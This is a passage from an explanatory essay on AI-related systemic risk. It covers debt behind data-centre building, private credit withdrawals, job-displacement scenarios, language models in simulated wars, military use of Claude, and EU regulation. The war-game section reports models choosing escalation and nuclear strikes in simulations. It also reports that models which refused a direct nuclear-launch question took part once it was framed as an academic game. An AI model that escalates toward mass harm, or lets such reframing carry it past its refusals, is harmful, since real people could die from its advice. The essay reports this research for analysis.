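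Meta has disclosed about $347 billion of leases that have not yet started, according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*. That is roughly a third of the total for the seven companies.

### How a disappointment would spread

Share prices would probably fall first, because investors can sell within seconds of reading poor sales figures. The *Overview* (2026) of the Federal Reserve's May report had already described pressure on asset prices as "elevated". Events unrelated to AI could also start the fall. *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, a chapter of the same report, warned that a long conflict in the Middle East could lead investors to abandon highly priced assets.

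Households tend to spend less when their savings shrink. Suppose American households lost $10 trillion on their shares and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost. Spending would fall by $300 billion a year, or about 1% of the American economy, and much of that drop would affect businesses unrelated to AI, such as shops and restaurants. The effect could be smaller, because wealthy people own most shares and may be able to absorb large losses without spending less.

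Companies would also cancel data centres, taking work from builders and equipment makers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, put the build-out at under half the housing boom's peak of 6.6% of GDP, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). If the build-out is about 3% of GDP, halving it would cut spending by about 1.5% of GDP. Some of that loss would fall on other countries, because America imports many of the chips.

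Long contracts would slow these cancellations. Under a take-or-pay contract, for example, a customer would keep paying its power company for unused electricity. This protects the power company but leaves the customer with the loss, and the customer may cut other spending to cover it.

Loan defaults would take longer to appear. A data centre may earn rent for 20 years, but its owner often borrows for only about five and then needs a new loan. Suppose the owner owes $80 million and has $8 million a year left after running costs. At 6% interest, it can easily cover the $4.8 million annual interest. If nervous lenders want 11% on the new loan, the interest would rise to $8.8 million a year and the owner could not pay it, even if its tenant had never missed the rent.

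There are early signs of this problem. Some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI debt, and companies have shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. It also cites a warning from Moody's, a credit-rating company, that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans due between 2027 and 2029.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskiest parts of the data-centre debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to a wider group of borrowers, including large technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and electricity companies. Much of that money is probably safe. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and the banks recovered half, the banks would lose about $50 billion. JPMorgan Chase alone earned more than that in 2025, although the losses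 would be harder to bear if they fell on a few weaker banks.

Barr worries more about investors who have bought shares with borrowed money. Suppose a hedge fund buys $100 of shares with $25 of its own money and $75 of debt, and its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least a quarter of the shares' value. If prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $90, but the fund still owes $75, so its own money has shrunk to $15. With $15, it can hold only $60 of shares, so it has to sell $30, a third of what it holds.

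If many funds do this at once, they cause a fire sale. The funds may sell whatever they can sell fastest, including shares in companies with no link to AI. The banks that lend to these funds could lose money if prices fall faster than the funds can sell.

Barr said that opacity makes sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", the problem AIG's counterparties had in 2008. In such a sell-off, even a lender with no bad loans could find it expensive to borrow.

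### The telecoms boom and the case for calm

The Fed compared the AI boom with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when phone and internet companies borrowed to lay fibre-optic cable for traffic they expected within a few years. Barr said that the largest cloud companies' investment and borrowing since 2020 had not yet passed the totals for the telecoms boom, which the Fed counts from 1995, but "may do so soon".

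Telecoms had its own version of circular financing, in which equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their equipment. When those customers failed, the equipment makers lost both the loans and future sales. In 2002 WorldCom, a telecoms company that had committed accounting fraud, filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Shareholders lost enormous sums, but the recession of 2001 was mild and there was no banking crisis.

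The comparison is therefore partly reassuring, because an investment boom can end in heavy losses for investors without bringing down the banks. Circular financing in AI also relies more on buying shares than on making loans. Unlike a missed loan repayment, a collapse in a developer's share price is not a default.

AI investors are worse off in another respect, because AI chips can become outdated within a few years. Much of the fibre lay unused for years but still worked when traffic grew. A lender who takes over a half-empty data centre, however, may find that the chips, its most expensive contents, are worth little.

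Officials mostly expect limited direct losses. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, told Reuters in August that he was "not as worried" about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were managing it. In November, Barr pointed to the "still-limited amount of debt" behind the boom. He added that large banks have a lot of capital to absorb losses, and that demand might grow to exceed the capacity of the new data centres.

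These are good reasons, but they apply best to the seven large companies. Barr also said that weaker companies that depend on outside money were paying much more for it and turning to more complicated loans. Debt is limited today, but it may not stay that way if companies keep borrowing at the pace of 2026.

Investors have become more worried about AI. The Fed surveyed 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and other firms in September and October, and 20 of them (87%) named AI as a risk to the financial system. The share was 50% in May and, according to WICPA's *Fed survey*, 30% in November 2025. The sample was small, and respondents were naming the risks that stood out, not estimating how likely a crash was. Some had cyberattacks in mind rather than debt. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that concern about a broad fall in risky assets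 also rose, from 35% to 52%.

### When AI succeeds too quickly

Slides by the BIS economist Leonardo Gambacorta set out two ways AI could affect jobs. In the optimistic one, AI raises productivity with little disruption, and the risk to finance is small. In the other, AI that can do most human intellectual work displaces huge numbers of workers and shifts wealth and income, which leads to defaults and financial instability. He suggests the outcome may fall somewhere in between.

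Investors saw a small example of the second possibility in early 2026. On 30 January, Anthropic released add-ons that let its AI agent do legal, sales and other office work. Within days, investors were selling shares in software and data companies that they thought such agents might replace. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, fell about 16% in a day. Reuters estimated that the software and services companies in the S&P 500 had lost about $830 billion of market value in a little over a week.

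No AI system had failed, and few of these companies had yet lost customers to the new products. Investors were guessing about profits many years away. A subscription company may look healthy for a long time before its customers leave, so no one could tell from its current sales whether the investors were right.

The fall alarmed lenders as well as shareholders. Private credit funds, which lend to companies without a bank or a public bond sale, had lent heavily to software companies because subscription income seemed dependable. Analysts commonly estimate that software makes up between a fifth and a quarter of these funds' lending.

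A lower share price does not by itself harm a lender. If a software company is worth 100 and owes 40, its value can fall to 70 and the loan is still covered. But when the loan falls due, a lender willing to lend 40% of the company's value would now offer only 28, so the company must raise the other 12 elsewhere or sell assets.

### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Some private credit funds are open to individual investors, who can usually ask for their money back every three months. The loans last for years and are hard to sell, so each fund typically limits total withdrawals to 5% of its value per quarter.

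Early in 2026, withdrawal requests exceeded that limit. Investors in a large BlackRock fund, HPS Corporate Lending, asked to withdraw 9.3% of its value, and the fund paid out 5%. Blackstone's BCRED received requests for 7.9% and met them all, partly with money from Blackstone and its staff. Blue Owl ended regular withdrawals from one of its funds and said it would return money to investors as it sold or collected the fund's loans.

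Worries about software were only one reason investors withdrew money from the funds. Two American companies, First Brands and Tricolor, had collapsed in autumn 2025 amid allegations of fraud, which made people doubt lending standards generally. Falling interest rates had also reduced what the funds paid. The withdrawal figures alone don't show how much of the alarm was about AI.

The withdrawal limits prevented a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank, which lost about 25% of its deposits in a day. If a fund limits withdrawals to 5% each quarter, investors would need about three and a half years to withdraw half of its money, so the manager has time to wait for loans to be repaid instead of selling them cheaply.

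But limits can also lead investors to request more money than they need, or to request it early. In BlackRock's case, investors received about 54 cents for every dollar they requested, so someone who needs $10,000 may ask for twice as much next time. These requests can make a fund look weaker than it is.

Private lenders could lose money whether AI disappoints or succeeds. Data centres may struggle to repay their loans if demand for AI is too weak, and software companies may struggle to repay theirs if AI replaces their products. A fund that has made both kinds of loan is partly protected, because what hurts one kind often helps the other. But it could lose on both if AI became good enough to replace much of today's software and so cheap that data centres earned too little to repay their debts.

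### Citrini's scenario of mass displacement

On 22 February 2026, the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional report dated June 2028. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction, but shares in several companies mentioned in the report, including American Express and DoorDash, fell on the next trading day.

In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI agents, and the laid-off workers spend less. Other companies then sell less and cut costs by buying more AI, which puts more people out of work. By June 2028, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak.

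In Citrini's scenario, the damage spreads to finance through two kinds of loan. Software companies default on their private credit, which harms the life insurers that invested in it. Well-paid workers then lose their jobs and struggle to pay their mortgages. In 2008 many American mortgages had been unsound from the start, but these borrowers had good jobs and good credit when they took out their loans, so even a bank that checked every application carefully would have been exposed.

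Unemployment was a little over 4% when Citrini published. In the scenario it rises to 10.2% in 28 months, which would put about 10 million more Americans out of work, or around 350,000 a month. The American economy lost jobs at about that rate during and after the 2008 financial crisis, but those losses followed a collapse in lending and house building. In the scenario, companies would have to replace people with software at the same pace. Doing that takes new contracts, testing and retraining, even when the software is ready.

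Frank Flight, a strategist at the trading firm Citadel Securities, replied two days later. He pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers, whose work AI does unusually well, had risen by 11% in a year. He also expected companies to adopt AI gradually. If they all tried to replace workers at once, he argued, the price of computing power would rise until employing people was cheaper again.

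The recovery in job advertisements is weaker evidence than it seems, because it followed a large fall. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to those in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar decline. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, published the same year, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours.

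Neither study supports the idea of mass displacement, but both used data from before the more capable agents of 2026. The Stanford result could also be an early sign of broader job losses, since a company that needs fewer people will often stop hiring beginners before it dismisses experienced staff. Those dismissals would be a much greater risk to lenders than the hiring slowdown, because young people who can't find a first job usually don't have mortgages.

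The deeper disagreement is about what happens to the money companies save. Citrini argued that AI agents buy no meals or holidays, so the money stops circulating. Critics reply that the money does not disappear, because companies may lower their prices, which leaves customers with more to spend, or they may invest their profits or pay them to shareholders. Citrini would answer that shareholders are mostly wealthy and save more of any extra income than the workers did. Total spending could then fall for a while, but probably by much less than the lost wages.

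Citrini also described the downward spiral as having no natural brake. In the earlier cascade arithmetic, this would require R to be at least 1, so that each lost job led, on average, to at least one more. If each lost job instead led to another 0.3 through weaker spending, 7 million initial losses would grow to a total of 10 million and then stop. Unemployment benefits and lower interest rates reduce R, and a government facing 10% unemployment would almost certainly use them.

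Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said on 16 November that its staff had started to model both kinds of shock, in scenarios ranging from an AI-driven boom to an AI disappointment, Lichtenberg reports. The Fed has more experience with the disappointment, to which it can respond by cutting interest rates and lending to sound banks until markets recover. Cheaper loans would help borrowers less if AI had permanently replaced their jobs, because they would need a new income and not just more time to pay.

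## Language models in simulated wars

Leaders in a military crisis may have minutes to respond, while a central bank that sees job losses coming usually has months. Some researchers fear that automated weapons and AI advisers will leave military leaders even less time. Nobody has shown that an AI system has started or widened a real war. Most of the evidence about how language models behave in a crisis comes from simulated wars, though armed forces now use such models in real wars too.

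### The flash war and the false alarm of 1983

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, has warned of a "flash war", named after the flash crash, in which trading programs reacted to each other's sales. For example, two countries might patrol the same sea with armed drones programmed to respond to any attack immediately. If one drone misclassified a collision as an attack and fired, the other side's drones would fire back. Missile batteries on the shore would then join in, and people would die before either government knew about the fighting.

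The danger depends on both how strongly and how fast each side responds. If every reply is 20% stronger than the action that provoked it, the tenth reply is about six times as strong as the original action. If every reply is 20% weaker, the tenth is about a tenth as strong, and the clash dies out however fast the replies come. Speed matters when the replies are growing, because governments have ten hours to call each other if ten replies come an hour apart, but only ten seconds if they come a second apart.

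The Chicago exchange could pause E-mini trading in 2010 because every trader used its computers, but nobody can pause two armies in the same way. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, but it can help only if someone has time to use it.

A false alarm in the Soviet Union, which involved no AI, shows how a person can use a few minutes to judge whether a warning is real. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very tense. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for launches.

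Petrov distrusted the new system, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radar also failed to confirm the launches. This kind of knowledge can greatly change the odds that an alarm is real. Suppose, for illustration, that a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any night, while the system gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. If just 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but most false alarms look like this, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. A machine programmed to retaliate at every alarm would almost always be responding to a false alarm.

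Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might also have waited for confirmation from radar, so we don't know how close the world came to war. Delay can be dangerous in a real attack, because a country that waits may lose its weapons before it can launch them. That fear is one reason governments want faster systems.

### Eight countries run by one model

Whether replies grow or shrink depends partly on who chooses them. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight countries for 14 simulated days. The countries were named after colours and loosely resembled real ones. Orange, for example, wanted to recover its historic territory. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear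 attack. Another model then summarised the consequences for everyone.

The game had three versions, which began just after one country had invaded another, just after one had hacked another, or with no prior incident. Rivera and colleagues ran each version ten times with each of five models, for a total of 150 games. The models, all now several generations old, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 Chat. In each game, one model controlled all eight countries. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

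Countries received −2 points for a step such as peace talks, 0 for waiting, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation such as trade restrictions, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A country's escalation score was its total for the day. Every model's average score was positive in every version, and none fell significantly over the fortnight. GPT-3.5's score rose from about 10 to 26 in the version with no initial conflict. In some games, scores suddenly rose by more than half in a day. All the models built up their armed forces.

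But a positive score is weak evidence of aggression. Forming an alliance counts as posturing and earns 4 points, so a country that forms one alliance and opens one set of peace talks scores 2. Violent actions are stronger evidence. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat occasionally launched nuclear attacks, even in the version with no initial conflict, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did.

GPT-4-Base, which had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm, chose a nuclear attack in about 7% of its actions. It once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." The 7% figure is poor evidence of a strategy, because two of the 27 options were nuclear and random choice would have picked one of them 7.4% of the time. However, the model's choices were not simply random, since it used other kinds of violence less often than random choice would have.

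### Simulated teams and human experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with academic, government, military or intelligence backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. They first decided when a naval group could fire and whether it could use a new AI weapon. In the second round, they chose how to respond after the weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

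GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o played the same game, 80 times in each set-up. A single model wrote a team's discussion and then gave its decision. GPT-3.5 roughly matched how often the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. All three were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to favour letting the AI weapon select targets for a person to approve.

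The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when instructed to. Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the decisions. A commander who used such a model to hear a range of opinions would mostly hear the same opinion repeated.

Newer models may imitate human players better, and the similarity between models' and people's choices depends partly on which actions count as aggressive. This experiment counts gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, though a cautious government might do it to avoid a mistake. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with each other.

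### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21.

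On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement, without seeing the opponent's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. These weapons are meant for use against forces or bases, and under the game's rules using one ranked well below all-out war. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

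GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. A developer who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was. The deadline may not fully explain the difference, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines, some involving a threat to the country's survival.

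All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning or a series of tactical strikes, and a rule meant to simulate accidents escalated the action to all-out war. This account comes from the paper's main text; some of the footnotes incorrectly describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of moving up by one to three steps. At 10%, a player who takes 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident. Real nuclear forces went through many Cold War alerts without an accidental strike, so the rule's accident rate is probably much too high.

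The other rules also rewarded escalation, and neither side lost points for deaths. Territory moved towards whichever side had taken the more extreme action, and a side that gained enough of it won. A threat to destroy cities had much less effect until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Although the models could not see the numbers behind the rules, they could see who gained ground after each turn.

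### Comparing the nuclear results

The experiments define nuclear use differently and report it in different units.

| Experiment | Nuclear action | How often it occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rivera and colleagues | Tactical strike or full attack | GPT-4 and Claude 2: never; GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat: 0.1–0.2% of actions; GPT-4-Base: about 7% of actions |
| Lamparth and colleagues | None available | Not applicable |
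| Payne | Tactical strike or anything more extreme | 95% of games |
| Payne | Threat to destroy cities, or anything more extreme | 76% of games |
| Payne | All-out war | Three cases, one of them deliberate |

The 0.2% figure is a share of actions and the 95% figure is a share of games, so the gap between them does not show that models became hundreds of times more warlike in two years. In the version with no initial conflict, the eight countries controlled by GPT-3.5 took around 570 actions per game in total, so 0.21% is an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per game. A few very violent games could account for most of those attacks.

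### How far the games resemble a real crisis

Small changes to the instructions can greatly alter the results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Asking it to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. With the original instructions, making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

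The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear attacks from 0.08 per country per game to zero. But ten games are too few to rule out nuclear attacks in up to about one game in four. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and GPT-5.2's defeats in the later crisis games show that a restrained player can lose to an aggressive one. If a sentence or two can make a model more cautious, a careless or hostile user can probably make it more aggressive just as easily.

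Instructions can also backfire. When Lamparth and colleagues gave the models the president's three priorities, the last of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, GPT-3.5 became more likely to recommend firing at Chinese vessels. The first priority was to protect American lives, and the model may have given that more weight. GPT-4 did not recommend firing more often, but it became less likely to recommend holding fire.

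*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to discuss a nuclear launch when asked directly, but that all nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons and nobody can retaliate. The test changes only the language of the prompt, to find out whether a model gives an officer different advice in Japanese than in English. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither paper repeats the 21-game tournament, so the tournament's results still rest on one small set of games.

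A model may use nuclear weapons more freely in a game because they make the game interesting. This explanation cannot account for everything, since GPT-3.5 used them after being told that the consequences were real. But text alone cannot recreate the fear of a leader whose family might die.

The games also leave out the chain of command. A strike happened as soon as a model chose it, whereas a real recommendation would pass through officers, lawyers and political leaders. If a model wrongly recommends an attack in 1% of cases and reviewers catch nine out of ten mistakes, 0.1% of cases end in a wrongful attack. If the reviewers are rushed or trust the model too much and catch only one in ten, the figure is 0.9%. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders advised by a model might come to carry out its proposals with little thought.

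None of these experiments tested the speed that makes a flash war frightening, because each turn ended only after all the players had chosen. The results suggest that some models, under some rules, respond to force with more force. They don't show how fast a real clash would grow or whether people could stop it.

### How AI could prevent mistakes

People make mistakes in a crisis too, and software might catch some of them. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computer records showed it climbing. A system that pointed out this contradiction might have made the captain wait.

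Decision aids could also help before a crisis begins. Lamparth and colleagues advise against substituting current models for human judgement, but acknowledge that the models would make war games cheap enough to run in large numbers. Planners could try many ways of deterring an enemy and look for ones less likely to cause an accidental war. Payne sees similar uses, provided researchers first establish where models do and do not reason like people.

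An aid is most useful when it uses information that the original warning did not. In 1983, a second program analysing the same satellite data might also have mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches, which would have made the false alarm more convincing. Ground radar was a better check because clouds could not cause the same error in its readings.

### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that they were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data quickly. He said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when.

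Press reports, mostly based on unnamed sources, went further. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. According to The Washington Post, Claude worked within Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform that suggested targets and ranked them by importance. These accounts describe advice and do not show that a language model had authority to fire.

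The distinction matters less if the person who decides has no time to check. In 2024, the magazine +972 quoted Israeli officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that a system called Lavender had suggested in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders would need to know how long officers spent on each target, what other information they consulted and how often they rejected a suggestion to judge the American system, but the US military has not published this information.

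On the first day of the war, a missile struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian officials said more than 150 people had died. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry attributed the strike to outdated information about the site. The report did not establish that AI had caused the error. Software could help prevent such a strike by comparing old records with recent satellite pictures, but it could also pass outdated records along faster.

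American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Some missile defences can fire automatically once an operator has switched them to that mode. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a clearer commitment on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when they agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use them. An AI system that only gives warnings could still influence that decision, as a false alarm from Soviet satellites nearly did in 1983.

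### The US government's break with Anthropic

On 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The military had been relying on Claude for classified work, but Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose.

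Anthropic argued that AI models were not yet reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not adequately limit the surveillance that AI made possible. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using the model for either purpose, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Both sides had a valid concern about dependence, since a government does not want a supplier to be able to veto its wartime plans, and a supplier has little control over a model once it is running on a classified network.

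Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can keep a company's products out of military contracts. The same night, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Trump's order gave it six months to phase out the model, and The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran within hours of the order. In the terms used for finance, Claude had low substitutability, because engineers had connected it to other software and staff had learned how to work with it.

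A replacement model might also give different advice. In one of Payne's crisis scenarios, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played both sides of the same scenario, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Real military systems have different instructions and safeguards, so we can't infer from these games which model would be safer in practice. But an officer who has learned when to distrust one model would have to learn this again for its replacement, perhaps during a war.

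Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law. By then, while the government was trying to remove one of Anthropic's models from military systems, other officials were warning banks about the abilities of its Mythos model, which the government treated as a serious national security matter.

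### From a military crisis to markets and civilian services

Energy is the best-documented link between war and the wider economy. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. In March 2026, without any AI failure, shipping there largely stopped and the price of oil rose above $100 a barrel. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day, so a rise of $30 a barrel adds about $3 billion to the daily bill. Airlines, farmers and households then pay more for fuel.

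There is also good evidence that military cyberattacks spread to civilians, though the two examples here did not depend on AI. In June 2017, Russian military hackers sent the destructive program NotPetya to Ukrainian organisations through an update to widely used tax software. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the US government estimated the damage at around $10 billion. In February 2022, an attack on the satellite company Viasat at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine also cut off remote monitoring and control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, although the turbines kept running.

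Physical attacks on shared computing are a newer link. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that such attacks can disrupt online services.

False military news can also move markets, as a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly did in 2023. Nobody has documented a case in which an AI system misread a military event and caused lasting financial damage. Conversely, a military system might treat a sudden bank or telephone outage in its own country as the start of an attack. There is no public evidence that this has happened either. An analyst who knew about a faulty software update that morning would have good reason to wait before drawing that conclusion.

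Banks and armed forces also buy AI from some of the same companies, so a bad update from one supplier, or a successful attack on it, could affect both at once. Separate copies of a model on classified networks offer some protection, but not against a flaw in the model itself.

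## Two European laws on shared technological risk

When one company supplies AI to banks, a power company and a defence ministry, no single authority supervises all three uses. Two European Union laws each cover part of the problem. The AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms and the technology companies they depend on.

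### How the AI Act defines systemic risk

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" more narrowly than economists do. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the Act's definition into three parts. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. It must be able to spread at scale from the model to the products that other companies build on it. It must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

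Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training instead. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. If 10,000 chips each did 400 trillion of these a second, they would reach the threshold in about a month. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based partly on how many businesses use it.

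The threshold is based on the effort that went into a model rather than how many people depend on it, so it could exclude a small model inside every bank's payment software and would include a huge model with few users. Hacker and colleagues think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, identifies systemic risk better. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

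### The developer's duties and the Code of Practice

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

A Code of Practice, which experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. It names four systemic risks: loss of control over a model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers can rely on the Code to show that they comply. Hacker and colleagues write that following it creates a legal presumption of compliance, but under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act it does not.

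The Code's list of four systemic risks does not include a failure that spreads through banks or power grids. The Code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, so a developer could add such a failure to its own list. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will do much to address large-scale discrimination, which the Code's list also omits, because attention will go to the four named risks. The same is probably true of infrastructure failures.

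Lawmakers considered cascades when writing the Act, whose preamble mentions disruption of critical sectors and a "chain reaction" that could affect an entire city. But the word "specific" in the definition may exclude many of them. Hacker and colleagues compare three ways to read the word and conclude that a risk qualifies only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. An AI-planned attack on banks would qualify, because more advanced models are better at hacking, but an update that made a model misread dates probably would not, because an older model with the same fault could do just as much harm.

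Even when the duties apply, they fall on a developer that can see only part of the chain. The developer can make the first failure less likely. But R, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, depends mostly on how its customers are connected to each other, and the developer may know nothing about their loans or power supplies. If models from several developers make the same mistake, each developer is responsible only for its own model. Cecchetti and colleagues also warn that current rules, including the AI Act, focus on protecting individuals and may not go far enough on systemic risk.

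### Enforcement, delays and military uses

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that a late amendment, the AI Omnibus, left that starting date unchanged.

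The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are classified by their purpose and not by how capable their models are. Rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment and critical infrastructure, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

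A high-risk system on the market before its deadline does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and put off redesigns afterwards.

The high-risk category also omits some systems whose failures could spread. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so these rules would not cover a fraud model shared by a hundred banks. In electricity supply, the category includes only "safety components". The Omnibus clarified that a tool meant purely to improve efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property. Someone therefore has to judge in advance whether, for example, a bad forecast of electricity demand could hurt anyone, and such indirect harm is easy to miss.

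The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company uses them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act still covers systems sold for both military and civilian use, and a developer that also sells its general-purpose model to an army still has its duties for that model. But the Act gives the Commission no power to examine how a defence ministry uses its own copy of the model on a classified network.

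### DORA and the suppliers that banks share

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, focuses on the firms that depend on technology. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must file initial, intermediate and final reports on major computer incidents. The initial report is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm noticed the problem. In *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, Walker (2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual summary of these reports.

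Each firm must also keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and submit it every year. Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027* warns that a register that understates a firm's dependencies misleads supervisors about its risks. Together, the registers can show supervisors that many banks use the same supplier, which no bank could learn from its own records. The registers are less likely to reveal a model hidden inside another company's product. DORA requires banks to list the subcontractors behind their most important services, but a bank can't list a subcontractor it doesn't know about.

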